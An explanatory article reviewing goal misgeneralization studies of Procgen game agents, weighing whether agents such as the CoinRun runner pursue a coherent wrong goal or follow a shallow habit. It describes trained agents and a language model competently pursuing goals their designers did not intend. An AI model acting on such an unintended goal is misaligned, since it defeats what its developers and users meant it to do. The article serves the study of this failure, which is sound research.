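# Wrong goals or shallow heuristics? Reanalyses of the best-known cases of goal misgeneralization

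## The original cases and the question they raised

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system trained on correct feedback stays skilful in new situations but uses its skill for something its designers did not intend. The best-known examples are small neural networks that play simple video games. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented four of them on the forum LessWrong in June 2021 (jbkjr is the forum name of Jack Koch). A year later, the full study, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), presented them as the first empirical demonstrations of the problem, which it called goal misgeneralization, a name proposed by Rohin Shah of DeepMind. In each game, the researchers trained an agent until it played well, then changed one thing about the levels. The agent still dodged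 monsters or navigated mazes as before, but it headed for the wrong thing.

Researchers had discussed failures of this kind since at least 2016 but had no example, so the game-playing agents became the standard evidence that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal. Researchers later studied the same games, and in one case one of the original trained networks, to find out whether the agents had goals at all.

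### How the agents learned

All the agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At every time step, the agent observes its state, performs an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning*). Training improves the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into probabilities over its possible actions. Here the policy is a neural network. Its weights start out random, so the agent acts more or less at random at first. Over millions of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

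The reward measures how well the agent did but doesn't show why. When an agent touches a coin and scores 10, the algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely in similar situations. It would make the same adjustment if the agent had scored 10 for reaching the wall behind the coin.

Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method called Proximal Policy Optimization, so each of their networks has two outputs on top of shared image-processing layers. The actor is the policy proper and chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the present state *s*, a quantity usually written V(s). *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes the critic's feedback to the actor as a temporal-difference error. In its simplest form this is

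r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that the action led to, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 (0.999 in these experiments) that makes later reward count for a little less. A positive error means that the action turned out better than the critic had estimated, and the algorithm then makes that action more likely. After training the critic plays no further part. jbkjr and Langosco point out that the agent does not consult the value estimate when it picks a move, so the actor and the critic can in principle come to favour different things.

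The networks also have no memory. Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent layers of the design they borrowed and fed the network one frame at a time. Each move depends only on the current frame, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. An agent that has run past a coin has no record of it once the coin is off the screen.

### Training levels and test levels

The games come from Procgen, a set of 16 that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to test whether agents learn skills or memorize levels. The levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a program uses a random number to set each level's layout, background and obstacle positions. In one experiment, the Procgen team trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several. When the team then put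 the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on unfamiliar levels as on familiar ones. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, so those agents were unlikely to be replaying memorized routes.

Researchers normally draw training and test levels from the same distribution, meaning the same generator with the same settings. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the game CoinRun, used this method to measure whether an agent copes with new levels of a familiar kind. An out-of-distribution test changes the generator so that the agent meets a kind of situation that training did not include. Langosco and colleagues made one such change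 per game. Their 100,000 CoinRun training levels varied in platforms, monsters and backgrounds, but the coin always stood by the end wall, so nothing in those levels distinguished the coin from its location.

### The four games

CoinRun is a platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The character starts at the far left and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and deadly chasms to a single coin at the far right. The coin is worth 10, nothing else is worth anything, and touching the coin ends the level. At test time the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent generally ran straight past it, still clearing the obstacles, and carried on to the end of the level. (It did sometimes hit the coin by accident, since the coin often lay in its path.)

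The result does not seem to depend on the details of the training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and a network that does have memory. They found the same behaviour when averaging over 10 random seeds, which set the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights. In the accompanying videos, the agent reaches the end of the level without the coin, and the episode eventually times out with a reward of zero.

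In Maze I, the agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. The level generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares, so the mouse has to backtrack after a wrong turn. In the ordinary Procgen game, the cheese can be anywhere. The researchers trained the agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then tested it on the ordinary game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner, and those agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined the internals of a network from this work that was trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block.

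In Maze II, the training mazes held a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that position was not a cue. The test mazes held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match its old target's colour or shape, but not both. It usually went for the gem. The 2021 version used a yellow gem in training and then a yellow star and a red gem in testing, and the agent again favoured colour. Maze II is unusual among these cases because the training reward does not determine which choice is correct. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this, and count the behaviour as goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines.

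Matthew Barnett came up with the idea for Keys and Chests, which the researchers built from the Procgen game Heist. Each level is a maze containing keys and chests. The agent adds a key to its inventory by reaching it, and opening a chest uses up one key and earns the only reward in the game. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Keys were therefore scarce, so an agent that collected every key it could would do well. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen. That would be strange behaviour for an agent that understood what keys are for, and it looks more like an attraction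 to anything on the screen that resembles a key.

### Two definitions, both behavioural

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which, after the change, an agent keeps its skills but scores badly because it "appears to optimize a different reward" from the one it was trained on. They call the training reward the intended objective and the reward the agent appears to optimize its behavioural objective. They propose that the behavioural objective is to reach the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun, the upper right corner in Maze I and the yellow object in Maze II, and to gather keys in the remaining game. Each of these is a proxy, a feature that accompanies reward in training but may not do so later. A formal version of the definition compares how well a goal-directed agent and a mechanical device would account for the path taken.

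On this account, the failure requires two conditions. The training levels must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to the new environment, since otherwise the agent would not act competently there, and some proxy must track the reward in training but diverge from it at test time. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may not learn to pursue the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect it to do so when the proxy is easier to learn than the reward, either because it is simpler for the network to detect or because it appears more often, as keys do compared with opened chests.

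Shah and colleagues similarly describe a model that "behaves as though it is optimizing an unintended goal" although its feedback in training was correct. They call a model *capable* of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They call its behaviour *consistent with a goal* if an observer can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as doing the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in the test setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They added the requirement that the model be capable of the intended task, and their definition also covers systems that were never trained with reinforcement learning.

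One of those systems shows how little the definition requires of a goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, a prompt with ten example dialogues. Each was about a sum with two unknown letters, and in each the model asks for the missing values and then answers. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was. They describe the misgeneralized goal as querying the user at least once before answering, which many people would call a habit.

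Shah and colleagues write that their definition "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal", or any desire to pursue one. Langosco and colleagues allow that other objectives might explain the same behaviour (the CoinRun agent might be heading for a tall, left-facing wall) and say that a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. They also set aside mesa-optimization, the possibility that a trained network has learned to run its own optimization process. More recent definitions also describe behaviour rather than internal goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk that policies "behave as if in pursuit of the proxy goal". In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train maze agents on one target after another to see which preferences carry over. They refer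 to agents that perform competently while pursuing unintended goals.

### Breaking down is a different failure

Both definitions leave out a more ordinary failure, in which the agent stops functioning in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability generalization failure. In CoinRun, the agent dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In the slides for their conference talk, they illustrate this with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast.

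A single agent can both lose its capabilities and competently pursue a wrong goal, depending on what changes after training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a three-dimensional world, and it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, and the competent agent did far worse. This is why safety researchers treat goal misgeneralization as the more dangerous failure, since a capable agent with a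 wrong goal can reach bad outcomes that an incompetent one would never stumble into.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, where an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the specification is correct. In CoinRun, for example, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so.

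### One run to the right

In one test episode of CoinRun, the coin sits on a platform halfway along the level. The agent jumps over a saw, passes under the coin, clears a chasm and runs on to the end wall. Nobody disputes that this happens or that it fits the definitions of goal misgeneralization.

The cause of the run is much less clear. The agent may be trying to reach the end of the level, in which case it would try another path if the usual one were blocked. It may instead have a habit of moving right and enough skill at jumping to keep going, in which case it stops at the end of the level only because it can't move any further right. Or the network may contain a rule that depends on what is on the screen, one that would take the agent to a coin beside a wall but make it ignore a coin on a platform. In training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level, so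 all three mechanisms would have earned about the same reward, and the algorithm had no basis for selecting one over another.

The original descriptions are inconsistent about which of these possibilities they mean. jbkjr and Langosco write that the agent learned to "reach the far right end of the level", which is a destination, but elsewhere in the same post they call the behaviour an "action space proxy", a simple preference for moving right. By 2022, the actor's proxy in CoinRun was described as directional, while the critic appeared to have learned a location. Jacob Hilton, one of the creators of Procgen, commented under the 2021 post that the agent is without doubt "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". He may well be right, but this can be the best description of an agent's behaviour even if the agent represents no destination. Another commenter, adamShimi, noted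 that a simple preference explains Maze I less well, because finding the way through a maze to a corner is much more complex than always moving right.

Whether an agent has learned a wrong goal or a shallow heuristic matters for the argument about danger, because an agent that pursues an outcome will use its skills to get past whatever stands in the way, while one that only has a habit of moving right will not.

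The dispute has settled into three readings:

- **A coherent wrong goal.** The agent pursues a definite outcome, such as the end of the level or the corner of the maze, and that outcome explains what it does in new levels.
- **A habit or location bias.** The agent follows a shallow heuristic, a rule that maps cues to actions without representing an outcome to be reached, or it drifts in one direction or towards one region whatever is there.
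- **Context-triggered goals.** One policy holds several targets and features of the situation decide which of them wins, which is how Mini and colleagues describe their maze network, since it went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

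## The view that the agents pursue a coherent wrong goal

The papers that introduced these agents mostly describe them as pursuing the wrong goal, and there are good reasons for that description. When the coin is moved, the CoinRun agent still jumps over chasms and dodges saws and enemies. These are different responses to different sights, but they all bring the agent closer to the end of the level. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, treats this kind of unity as grounds for explaining behaviour by a goal. His example is an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and whose food-seeking behaviours share nothing physiological that sets them apart from its other behaviour.

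Different networks also go to the same destination, as the replication by Shah and colleagues showed. jbkjr and Langosco tested a network they had not trained, which Jacob Hilton and others had published with an earlier interpretability study of CoinRun. It ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, unless it ran into the coin by chance. Hilton later pointed out that this network had been trained on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so it faced two changes at once.

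In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper version of the forum post, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random from 0 to 10% of the time. As one would expect, the more often the coin was placed at random in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. A forum commenter, adamShimi, noticed that random placement 2% of the time cut these failures to about a third.

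None of this evidence distinguishes a goal from a habit, though. If training reliably produced a habit of running right, that habit would also appear across networks, and training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere would also weaken it.

The better argument is that the goal predicts what the agent does. Someone who knows only that the Maze I agent heads for the top-right corner can trace its path through a maze new to both of them, because only one route leads there. The rule "go up and right" would predict the path badly, since the route may go down or left for long stretches. Predicting the path from the network's weights would mean running the network. The goal can be stated in a few words and predicts the path nearly as well with almost no effort, which is hard to explain if it corresponds to nothing in the agent's behaviour.

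Langosco and colleagues state the view more strongly in the slides for their 2022 talk than in the paper. They write that the policy "is goal-directed" and that the threat is a non-random failure aimed at achieving a goal.

### The intentional stance

This style of argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) described three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, an observer traces the effects of energy through the machine, which would work in principle but take enormous effort. From the design stance, the observer relies on knowledge of the program and assumes that each part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the computer as rational, ascribes goals and information to it, and works out the best move given both. Dennett thought only the intentional stance was manageable against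 the best chess computers of the day, because they had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program.

His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system helps to explain and predict what it does. He did not conclude that the computers really have them, and he called the choice of stance pragmatic. Koch and colleagues adopted this standard in 2021. They say an agent has a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective is useful for predicting its behaviour. This excludes an agent that acts at random, and it does not require the network to represent the objective anywhere.

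In one of Dennett's examples, a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and we predict which way it will go by attributing to it a desire to get the cheese and avoid the cat. A desire for cheese does not predict what the mouse in Maze I will do, because that mouse ignores the cheese. Dennett observes that when such a prediction fails, people first revise what they think the creature knows or wants, and only later doubt that it is rational. The researchers did much the same when they changed the goal they attributed to the agent from the cheese to the corner, which then predicted its runs.

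An observer can keep explaining an agent's behavior by a goal for a long time if the goal may be revised after every surprise. Koch and colleagues described the Keys and Chests agent as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", which is a goal with an exception. In a comment on the forum post, adamShimi suggested that the agent might be collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. Both descriptions fit most of what the agent did.

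Taking the intentional stance, Hilton had no doubt that the CoinRun agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He had studied the inside of a CoinRun network, so his opinion carries weight. But his comment under the post by jbkjr and Langosco rejects the coin as the agent's goal without comparing the end of the level with a habit of moving right. Rohin Shah, in the same thread, found CoinRun a particularly clear case of robust capabilities with a non-robust objective, yet his summary describes the agent as learning "to move to the right". In 2021, nobody making this argument seemed to care much whether the agent was trying to reach a place or just moving in a direction.

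Koch defended the stance at length in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. He reads Dennett as holding that a system is an agent if ascribing beliefs and desires to it reliably predicts its behaviour, and that no observer-independent fact settles whether it is one. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) take a similar position within reinforcement learning, arguing that agency can only be measured relative to a reference frame. If that is right, the only question is which description best predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour, and it is a mistake to ask whether the agent *really* has a goal.

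That does not settle which inputs the description has to predict well on. Koch accepts that the intentional stance can fail under some distributional shifts, and that understanding a system's mechanism seems the best way to predict its behaviour on new kinds of input. Goal misgeneralization is entirely about new kinds of input. "Reach the end" and "move right" predict the same behaviour in an ordinary CoinRun level, so accurate predictions there don't support one description over the other.

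### The agent-or-device test

Koch and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a more rigorous definition of the behavioural objective was obviously desirable but beyond their project. One already existed. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had turned the intentional stance into a calculation, and the 2022 study adopted it. (Laurent Orseau himself joined the team late in the project.)

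The calculation compares two kinds of explanation for a trajectory τ, the record of what a system observed and did. A *device* is a rule that maps observations directly to actions. An *agent* chooses the best action for some reward function R, apart from occasional slips. Nobody knows in advance which device or which reward function is the right one, so the calculation averages over all the candidates of each kind:

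p_dev(τ) = Σ η(d) · p(τ | d), summed over devices d

p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R), summed over reward functions R

Here η is the prior, the weight each candidate receives before anyone looks at the trajectory. The weights on each side add up to 1, so each candidate on a long list gets little weight. A side that lists enough candidates to explain any trajectory therefore gains little when one of them fits.

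The likelihood p(τ | R) is the probability of the observed moves if the agent is pursuing R. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose a run has 20 moves, each with exactly one best action for R, and the agent takes it every time. The probability of the run is then (1 − ε)²⁰, which averages to 1/21. An agent choosing at random among four directions would produce those 20 moves about once in a trillion attempts. So even if R is one of several hundred candidates, it explains the run far better than chance does.

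Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices equal odds at the start. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

which is above one half exactly when p_agt is greater than p_dev. Langosco and colleagues build that condition into their definition. A policy has undergone goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment and p_agt exceeds p_dev for its trajectories there.

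The calculation can also identify the apparent goal. Each reward function has the posterior probability

P(R | τ) = η(R) · p(τ | R) / p_agt(τ)

and the behavioural objective is whatever receives most of it. A single run may leave several candidates in place, because a direct path to a square in the middle of a grid is also a good start on the way to squares beyond it. A second run from the opposite side eliminates most of those.

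Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. They allowed only the four balloons as goals. Their devices chose a direction based on the last move and the kind of square directly ahead, which still permits more than 10¹⁴ different rules. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the two likelihoods, so a lower score means a better explanation.

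| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Took a long detour to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 100% |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The wall-follower is the case closest to CoinRun. Its rule is to turn right when there is a wall in front. Orseau and colleagues argue that it seems less purposeful once someone states this rule, even if an observer might at first say that it wants to avoid walls.

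### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld. They fixed one goal square and generated four types of run from random starting squares:

- **In distribution:** the shortest path to the fixed square, which is also the correct goal.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the shortest path to the fixed square, although the correct goal is now somewhere else. They designed this to match what they had seen in the maze experiments.
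- **Capability failure:** random moves for 50 steps. If the run happens to cross one particular memorized path to the fixed square, it follows that path from there.
- **Robust agent:** the shortest path to the correct goal, wherever it is.

Their list of possible goals contained every accessible square, plus "wherever the correct goal is", all with equal weight.

For the misgeneralizing runs, the agent score was 14.1 and the device score 30. Converting the scores back to probabilities gives

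P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(14.1 − 30)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−15.9))

which leaves the device explanation a chance of about one in eight million. For the capability failures the scores were 72 for the agent and 69 for the device, so

P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(72 − 69)) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047

or just under 5%. The posteriors that Langosco and colleagues print differ slightly from these because they rounded the scores. A printed 72 and 69 could stand for a gap of anything from 2 to 4, which would put the probability of an agent anywhere between 12% and 2%. The direction of both results is safe, and it is the direction that the definition needs.

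### What the numbers leave open

Langosco and colleagues ran this calculation only on generated trajectories, not on the Procgen agents. A program had computed the misgeneralizing runs as shortest paths to a fixed square. The result shows that the test can recover a goal built into the trajectories, but it can't show that the CoinRun agent has one.

The check also leaves out the most important rival to goal-seeking, a competent habit such as running right and jumping over whatever is in the way. Three of the four types of run are shortest paths to a goal, and the other is mostly random. On the capability failures, the device explanation scored about 69, the same as guessing blindly among four directions for 50 moves (50 × ln 4). It beat the agent explanation there only because neither had found much of a pattern. The check therefore separates goal-seeking from noise, but the dispute over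 CoinRun is about whether the agent is seeking a goal or following a skilful habit.

The result also depends on which devices and goals are candidates. In the gridworld, the agents' input included their row and column, while the devices' input was only the type of the square ahead of them. Such a device cannot implement "drift towards the upper right until you get there", because it has no information about its position. The Procgen networks receive the whole frame as input, so a fair list of devices for them would have to be much richer. The list of goals can bias the result the other way, towards devices. Orseau and colleagues allowed four goals, and "avoid walls" was not among them, so their wall-follower could not have been classified as an agent with that goal.

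In another of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching it. With agents limited to a single goal for the whole run, the agent score was 92.1 against 64.5 for the devices, so the triangle looked like a device. When they allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the triangle looked like an agent. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching, so their version could classify a policy with several goals as having none.

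The problem remains even if the lists are as general as possible. If a device can be any computer program, some devices are themselves planners that pursue goals, and describing an agent as a device adds no more than the length of the planning program to the description. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalizes programs for computing time. But this can penalize devices so heavily that everything starts to look like an agent, so they suggest a handicap for agents to compensate. They acknowledge that the answer is a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

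A short corridor makes the dependence easy to see. It has ten squares in a row, and a system starts at the left end and takes nine steps to the right. "Always step right" and "reach the right-hand end" both predict every one of those steps, and they would agree from any other starting square too. The trajectories are identical, so more runs in the same corridor would not help. Ignoring slips, the probability of an agent then depends only on what else is on the two lists:

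- Suppose that the goal can be any of the ten squares. Only the last one fits the whole walk, so p_agt is 1/10. Suppose also that devices see only whether the next square to the right is free, and step left or right accordingly. Two of the four possible rules fit, so p_dev is 1/2. The probability of an agent is 17%.
- If only the two ends of the corridor can be goals, p_agt rises to 1/2 and the probability of an agent is 50%.
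- If all ten squares can be goals again, but a device has a separate instruction for each square, there are 1,024 possible devices. Two of them produce the walk, so p_dev is 1/512, and the probability of an agent is 98%.

Telling the two descriptions apart would require a different environment. If the only way to the right-hand end led left for a while, a system that always stepped right would get stuck. Letting the agent pass through the end wall would also distinguish them, and researchers have tried that in CoinRun.

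Orseau and colleagues discuss two examples that suggest how the original cases might differ. They treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. CoinRun looks similar. Its levels run from left to right, so "keep moving right and avoid hazards" is about as short as "reach the end". Orseau and colleagues' second example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network is entirely reactive and can play at a high level without searching ahead, but a list of its weights is vastly longer than "it wants to win at Go". Maze I is closer to AlphaGo, since "go to the corner" is much shorter than a rule for every turn in every maze. On behaviour alone, then, the case for a coherent goal is stronger in Maze I than in the better-known CoinRun.

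The Procgen networks are just as reactive as the one in the AlphaGo example, so in the literal sense they are all devices. A high probability of an agent would therefore mean only that a goal is the more economical description of such a network, not that the network contains a goal.

### What the original researchers did not claim

The researchers accepted that objectives other than the ones they named could explain the same runs. Koch and colleagues compared this to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a reward function from behaviour, where infinitely many reward functions may fit any policy observed in a fixed environment. They noted that watching the agent in environments that work differently can reduce the ambiguity, but their own tests mostly moved or replaced objects. They also expected that a better distinction might eventually replace the one between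 failures of capability and failures of objective. They claimed to have shown that failures of objective exist, but did not claim to have proved that they will occur in problems that matter.

Koch and colleagues call mesa-optimization a noteworthy special case of the problem they studied, but they did not claim to have found it. Their main inspiration was a 2019 paper about it, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Koch and colleagues' definition would cover a CoinRun agent that searched for the actions that scored best on an internal objective, but also one that ran right by reflex, as long as the end of the level was useful for predicting where it would go.

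## The view that the agents learned a habit or location bias

In CoinRun's training levels, an agent that keeps moving right and avoids whatever would kill it collects the coin without having to look for it. It needs no representation of the coin, the wall or the end of the level. On this view, the agent learned only this habit, and "reach the end of the level" merely describes where the habit leads.

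The way the game appears on screen makes this more plausible. The character stays in the centre of the picture while the level scrolls past, so the end wall is out of view for most of the run. During that time, nothing in the network's input indicates how far away the end is, and the network has no memory. It can still go the correct way because the correct way is the same in every frame. This could be described as a belief that the end lies to the right, but because that belief never varies, it has the same effect on behaviour as a constant preference for the rightward actions.

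An "action space proxy", as jbkjr and Langosco used the term, is simple to state in terms of the agent's moves but does not correspond to a simple visual feature such as a yellow coin. They suggested that training favours running right because "move as far right as possible" is about as simple as a policy can be. In 2021 they put the Maze I behaviour in the same category, but a year later Langosco and colleagues called the CoinRun behaviour a directional proxy and the Maze I behaviour a location proxy.

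In a maze, the habit would instead have to be a pull towards one region of the screen. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes maze agents that always learned a location and never a feature, whichever training method the researchers used, and suggests that position may be easier to learn. But a pull towards a region is hard to distinguish from the goal of getting there. The habit view is strongest in CoinRun, where the pull is in one direction and so is easier to distinguish from a goal.

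### What the agent does at the end wall

If the agent has a destination, it should behave differently once it has arrived. This can't be seen in the training levels, because each level ends when the agent arrives and touches the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent can reach the end of the level with time left.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) followed the original training recipe in *CoinRun* and then watched the trained agent on levels with displaced coins. In one example, the coin is still visible behind the agent when it reaches the right-hand wall. The agent keeps jumping against the wall and never turns round, so the level ends only at the limit of 1,000 time steps.

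Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish between two candidate objectives, "move right" and "move to the wall", which predict the same behaviour when the wall is solid. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and each time it went through and carried on to the right. This result makes it unlikely that the agent would stop more than about 3% of the time.

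This is the best single piece of evidence for the habit view, and it rules out the wall as the agent's destination. It is weaker evidence against destinations in general, because an agent trying to get as far right as possible would also go through the wall, which no longer marks the furthest point. The frames beyond the wall are also unlike any in training, so the agent's behavior there may only show what the network does by default when it sees nothing familiar, although a default of moving right is more or less the habit in question.

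*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a behavioural test of intention, under which an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does once that outcome is guaranteed. For example, GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help, then moved on to advice about aspirin when the user said an ambulance was on its way. By this test, the ordinary CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, because it keeps heading for the end of the level even when the coin is directly in front of it. An agent trained with coins in many places does change course, so it passes the test.

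The paper does not apply the test to the end of the level, but the two observations at the wall allow a rough attempt. Once the agent is at the end, that outcome is guaranteed, yet the agent keeps jumping or running to the right as before. By this test, it did not intend to reach the end either. This result deserves only modest weight, because the test suits systems that adapt well when their environment changes, and it is doubtful that the CoinRun agent does. A person who walked to a bus stop and then kept walking against the shelter wall would also fail the test, but we'd suspect that something was wrong with him before concluding that he never meant to go there.

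### The critic peaks somewhere else

In the wall experiment, Langosco and colleagues also recorded the critic's running estimate of future reward while the agent ran through the wall. In the typical run they show, the estimate peaks at around step 35, when the agent is just to the left of the wall, where the coin normally stands. The actor then moves on to places where the critic's estimate is lower.

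Two other measurements fit this picture of the critic. In the first, Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's value estimates for each group. The average was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

In the second, they produced attribution maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel of a frame would change the critic's estimate. In both training and test levels, the maps highlight the end wall at least as much as the coin, and they occasionally highlight enemies and saws. The sign of an attribution is often hard to interpret (a saw's is sometimes positive), so Langosco and colleagues rely only on its size. They acknowledge that the coin may still matter somewhat.

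These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the network has one goal, because no single outcome fits the outputs of both the actor and the critic, even though the two share image-processing layers and were trained together. If the goal were to reach the wall, the actor should stop there. If it were to get as far right as possible, the critic's estimate should keep rising on the far side of the wall. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor as having learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning that the critic's proxy diverges from the coin and the actor's proxy diverges from the critic's.

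The training rule explains how this can happen. The actor learns from the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose that early in training the agent steps right, from a frame that the critic values at 5 to one that it values at 5.1, and gets no reward. The error is 0 + 0.999 × 5.1 − 5, or about 0.09, which is positive, so stepping right becomes more likely. In the training levels, the critic's estimate tends to rise towards the right all the way to the coin, where the level ends. An actor trained on these errors can learn to go right without learning anything about the place where the estimate is highest.

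Now suppose the agent steps through the permeable wall and the estimate drops from 9 to 7. The error would be 0.999 × 7 − 9, or about −2, a strong signal against the step. But nobody is training the agent any more, so the signal has no effect.

A good reply to the charge of incoherence is that the critic's output is a forecast of reward, not a preference, and the critic does not choose actions. In the training levels, an agent beside the end wall was about to receive 10 points, so an accurate critic would give its highest estimate there whatever the actor's goal was. On this reading, the actor may well have a single coherent goal, and the critic forecasts badly in frames it never saw in training.

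The reply seems right, but it also takes away some of its defenders' evidence. The 950 images and the attribution maps are both measurements of the critic, so if researchers can't infer what the actor pursues from the critic, they can't use either to show that the agent's goal is the end of the level. The remaining evidence is the agent's behavior and whatever researchers can find in the part of the network that feeds the actor.

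Langosco and colleagues take the mismatch as a warning that an actor could have the wrong objective even if its critic had learned the true value of every state.

### An earlier study found a coin feature

Jacob Hilton and others studied the internals of a CoinRun network before anyone tested agents with the coin moved. They trained it for about 2 billion time steps and found that one of its middle layers detects the objects in the game. Some combinations of channels in that layer respond to saws, some to enemies, some to long left-facing walls and one to coins.

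The coin feature fed into the critic and usually raised its estimate of the chance of finishing the level. Once, the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step.

jbkjr and Langosco later found that the network from that study runs past a coin that is not at the end of the level, though a reader in 2020 could easily have concluded from the study that the agent was after the coin. The network had a coin detector that influenced its forecast of success, but the agent still did not go to the coin. The habit view explains this fairly easily. A coin on the screen helps predict that reward is close, but an agent that always runs right does not need it to choose a move.

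Hilton's team had also noticed that attributions in this game may be unreliable, because coins and long walls appear together at the end of every ordinary level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network might add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. Both versions give the same output on every training level but very different attribution maps.

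jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with displaced coins. The critic now generally gave the coin no positive attribution. The features changed as well. In the original study one feature picked out coins cleanly, while on the new levels several features contained coins mixed with saws or with coloured ground. They judged the results somewhat inconclusive. The network seemed sensitive to the coin in some way, and its sensitivity seemed to depend on what surrounded the coin.

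In his comment under the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Hilton gave several reasons for caution about this comparison:

- **Two versions of the game.** The original CoinRun, on which the network had trained, paints the character's speed into the top-left corner of each frame as two grey squares, and the Procgen test levels have no such squares. Hilton pointed out that networks trained on each version were available for a cleaner comparison.
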